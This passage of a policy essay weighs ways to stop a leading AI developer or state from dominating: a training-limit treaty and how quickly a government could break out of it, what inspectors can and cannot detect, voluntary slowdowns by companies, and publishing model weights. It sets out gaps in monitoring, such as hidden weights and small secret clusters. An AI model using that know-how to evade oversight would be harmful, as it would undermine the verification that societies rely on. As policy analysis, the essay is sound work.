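A government that openly breaks the treaty is a greater danger than a small secret cluster. The treaty leaves large data centres running so that people can keep using existing AI. In theory, a site with 100,000 H100s could exceed the treaty's limit on training in about three hours. Three hours of training would not produce a superintelligence, but a government that expelled the inspectors could continue for months. Scher and colleagues accept that breakout might be quick, and estimate that scrapping the chips and the factories that make them could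 lengthen it to a decade or more. They rejected this as too costly, as the irreversibility paradox would predict.

The treaty's approach to existing models is also out of date. The treaty mainly controls training, and its drafters warned that once AI could do much of the work of AI research, a treaty would also have to control how people used models. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that by September of that year AI had begun to help build its own successors across the industry, and he gave this as a reason to slow down. A training limit adopted now would leave the leading companies with models that could help them break out of it.

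### What inspectors could detect

Inspectors would have a reasonable chance of finding large data centres, because these use a great deal of power and thousands of expensive chips. New chips are easier to track than old ones because few factories make them. To trace chips already sold, Scher and colleagues would combine purchase records, intelligence, surprise inspections and whistleblowers. They doubt that asking owners to register their chips would work, since the United States and China would each assume the other was hiding some.

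Inside a known data centre, the main task is to tell whether the chips are training a new model or running an existing one. At first this would probably require inspectors with continuous physical access, because built-in monitoring is still at an early stage. Probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people can do the banned research, few enough to interview. A training run that used an unfamiliar method would also be evidence of such research.

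Inspectors could not reliably find a copy of a model's weights on a drive, a new idea a researcher had not written down, or a cluster small enough to fit in an ordinary building. If training became efficient enough for home computers, inspectors would have almost nothing to watch. A country that passed inspection would therefore probably have no large secret training project, but it might still be able to start one.

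Detection is also useless without a response. Scher and colleagues would start with diplomacy and sanctions, then let members disrupt the project by other means if those failed. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

### Slowdowns run by the companies

In June 2026 the AI company Anthropic argued that the world would benefit from being able to slow or temporarily halt work on the most advanced AI, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic's condition was that several leading developers in several countries stop on the same terms. In 2023 tens of thousands of people had signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause, but no company paused because, Lawfare explains, none could be confident the others would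 follow.

Amodei's September essay makes a milder proposal, under which companies would keep training models but give outside evaluators the same access as employees, so that others could verify any promise to slow down. Anthropic committed to this immediately, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would follow, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Amodei also hopes for an agreement with China on a "speed limit" for AI that improves itself, and compares it to Cold War treaties that capped missiles but let each country keep its deterrent.

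The comparison is weak in one respect, because a missile cap can leave two countries roughly equal, while slowing their AI development to the same speed keeps the leader ahead. Amodei wants this, and writes that pacing would give companies time for safety work without sacrificing "the United States' lead in AI". He hopes to make AI safer, which is a different aim from making other countries less dependent on American goodwill.

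In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei called pausing or stopping "both infeasible and undesirable", though he said Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely. The essay proposes laws limiting how fast AI can improve itself. Anthropic also adopted a small limit of its own. For 14 days after training a new leading model, it will not use the model for research on making future AI more capable.

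Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, added such waiting periods to an existing forecasting model. In that model, a 14-day wait delayed superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait delayed it by 126 days, because researchers could keep working with the previous AI model. Such forecasts are very uncertain, but both delays are far shorter than the year or two that Amodei hopes to gain. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the industry to a car near a cliff in thick fog and says the driver should stop.

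Anthropic has done more than wait 14 days. It delayed its next model by six weeks, and Amodei said he might extend the delay in January (Johnson, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, 2026). It also moved more than 100 staff to safety work (Constantin, *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, 2026). But earlier that month, an outside group said the company was developing AI twice as fast as the year before (ABC News, *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says*, 2026).

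Embedded evaluators might well notice if Anthropic broke its 14-day rule, but they couldn't make the company keep the rule or stop it from adopting a different one. Without a law or treaty, a voluntary slowdown lasts only as long as the company's leaders want it to.

### Giving the lead away

A leader could irreversibly end its monopoly on a model by publishing the weights. Once strangers have downloaded them, no government or company can get every copy back. Because the leader openly keeps its own copy, inspectors don't have to check whether it has hidden one.

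In a June 2026 post quoted by Willison (2026), the AI researcher Jeremy Howard proposed that the company with the best model should give everyone else access to it but not use it to develop more advanced AI. He wrote that this would stop the frontier from advancing and prevent a dangerous imbalance of power. The first claim is less convincing, because other companies could use the model to build a better one. The frontier could then still advance, with a different company in front each time. The type of access also matters, since a company can cut off customers who use a model through its servers but not people who have the weights.

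Publishing a model's weights would spread the danger along with the power. Anyone could remove the safeguards, and a model that can find flaws in software is as useful to a criminal as to a defender. For much the same reason, nuclear powers have never tried to end their advantage by giving other countries warheads. The industry is divided about the risk. The AI Daily Brief reports that nearly every major technology company signed a 2026 letter urging the US government to protect open-source AI, and that Anthropic did not.

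The leader could also pull ahead again. It would still have its staff, data and chips, and could begin training a better model the next day. Even with identical weights, a leader with 20% of the world's AI chips could run 400 times as many copies of the model as a small country with 0.05%.

Publishing the weights would have a more lasting effect if a treaty stopped everyone from training a better model. But it would also shorten breakout time by giving every potential cheat a stronger model to start from, and regulators could never undo this. A leader could reduce the risk of misuse by sharing the weights with only a few governments, but everyone else would then depend on a small group instead of a single leader.

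### Who would still be at the leader's mercy

By the republican standard, what matters is whether anyone outside the leader's control could stop it. Each arrangement leaves somebody without that protection.

| Arrangement | Who would still be at the leader's mercy |
|---|---|
| Public promises | Everyone, once the leader no longer needs other countries |
| Chips housed abroad | Any country the host would not risk its own safety to defend |
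| Defensive weapons | Anyone open to cyberattack, economic pressure or manipulation |
| Automatic penalties | Anyone the leader harms in a way that does not set off the trigger |
| Limits in chips or models | Everyone, if the leader has an undisclosed AI without the limits |
| Draft treaty | Countries that the United States and China both choose to ignore or coerce |
| Company slowdowns | Everyone outside the company, unless a government can enforce them |
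| Published weights | People with few chips of their own, who would also face more danger from criminals |

The draft treaty would probably help the United States and China most, because each could inspect the other and respond to cheating. Its governing council would begin with only those two members. Other countries could join the treaty, but they would have no vote on the council unless it expanded.

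Patell and Guest's devices also favour strong countries. The United States would accept them to avoid a war with a country able to start one. A country too weak to threaten war gives the United States no such reason, so the devices would protect it only if a stronger country insisted on including it.
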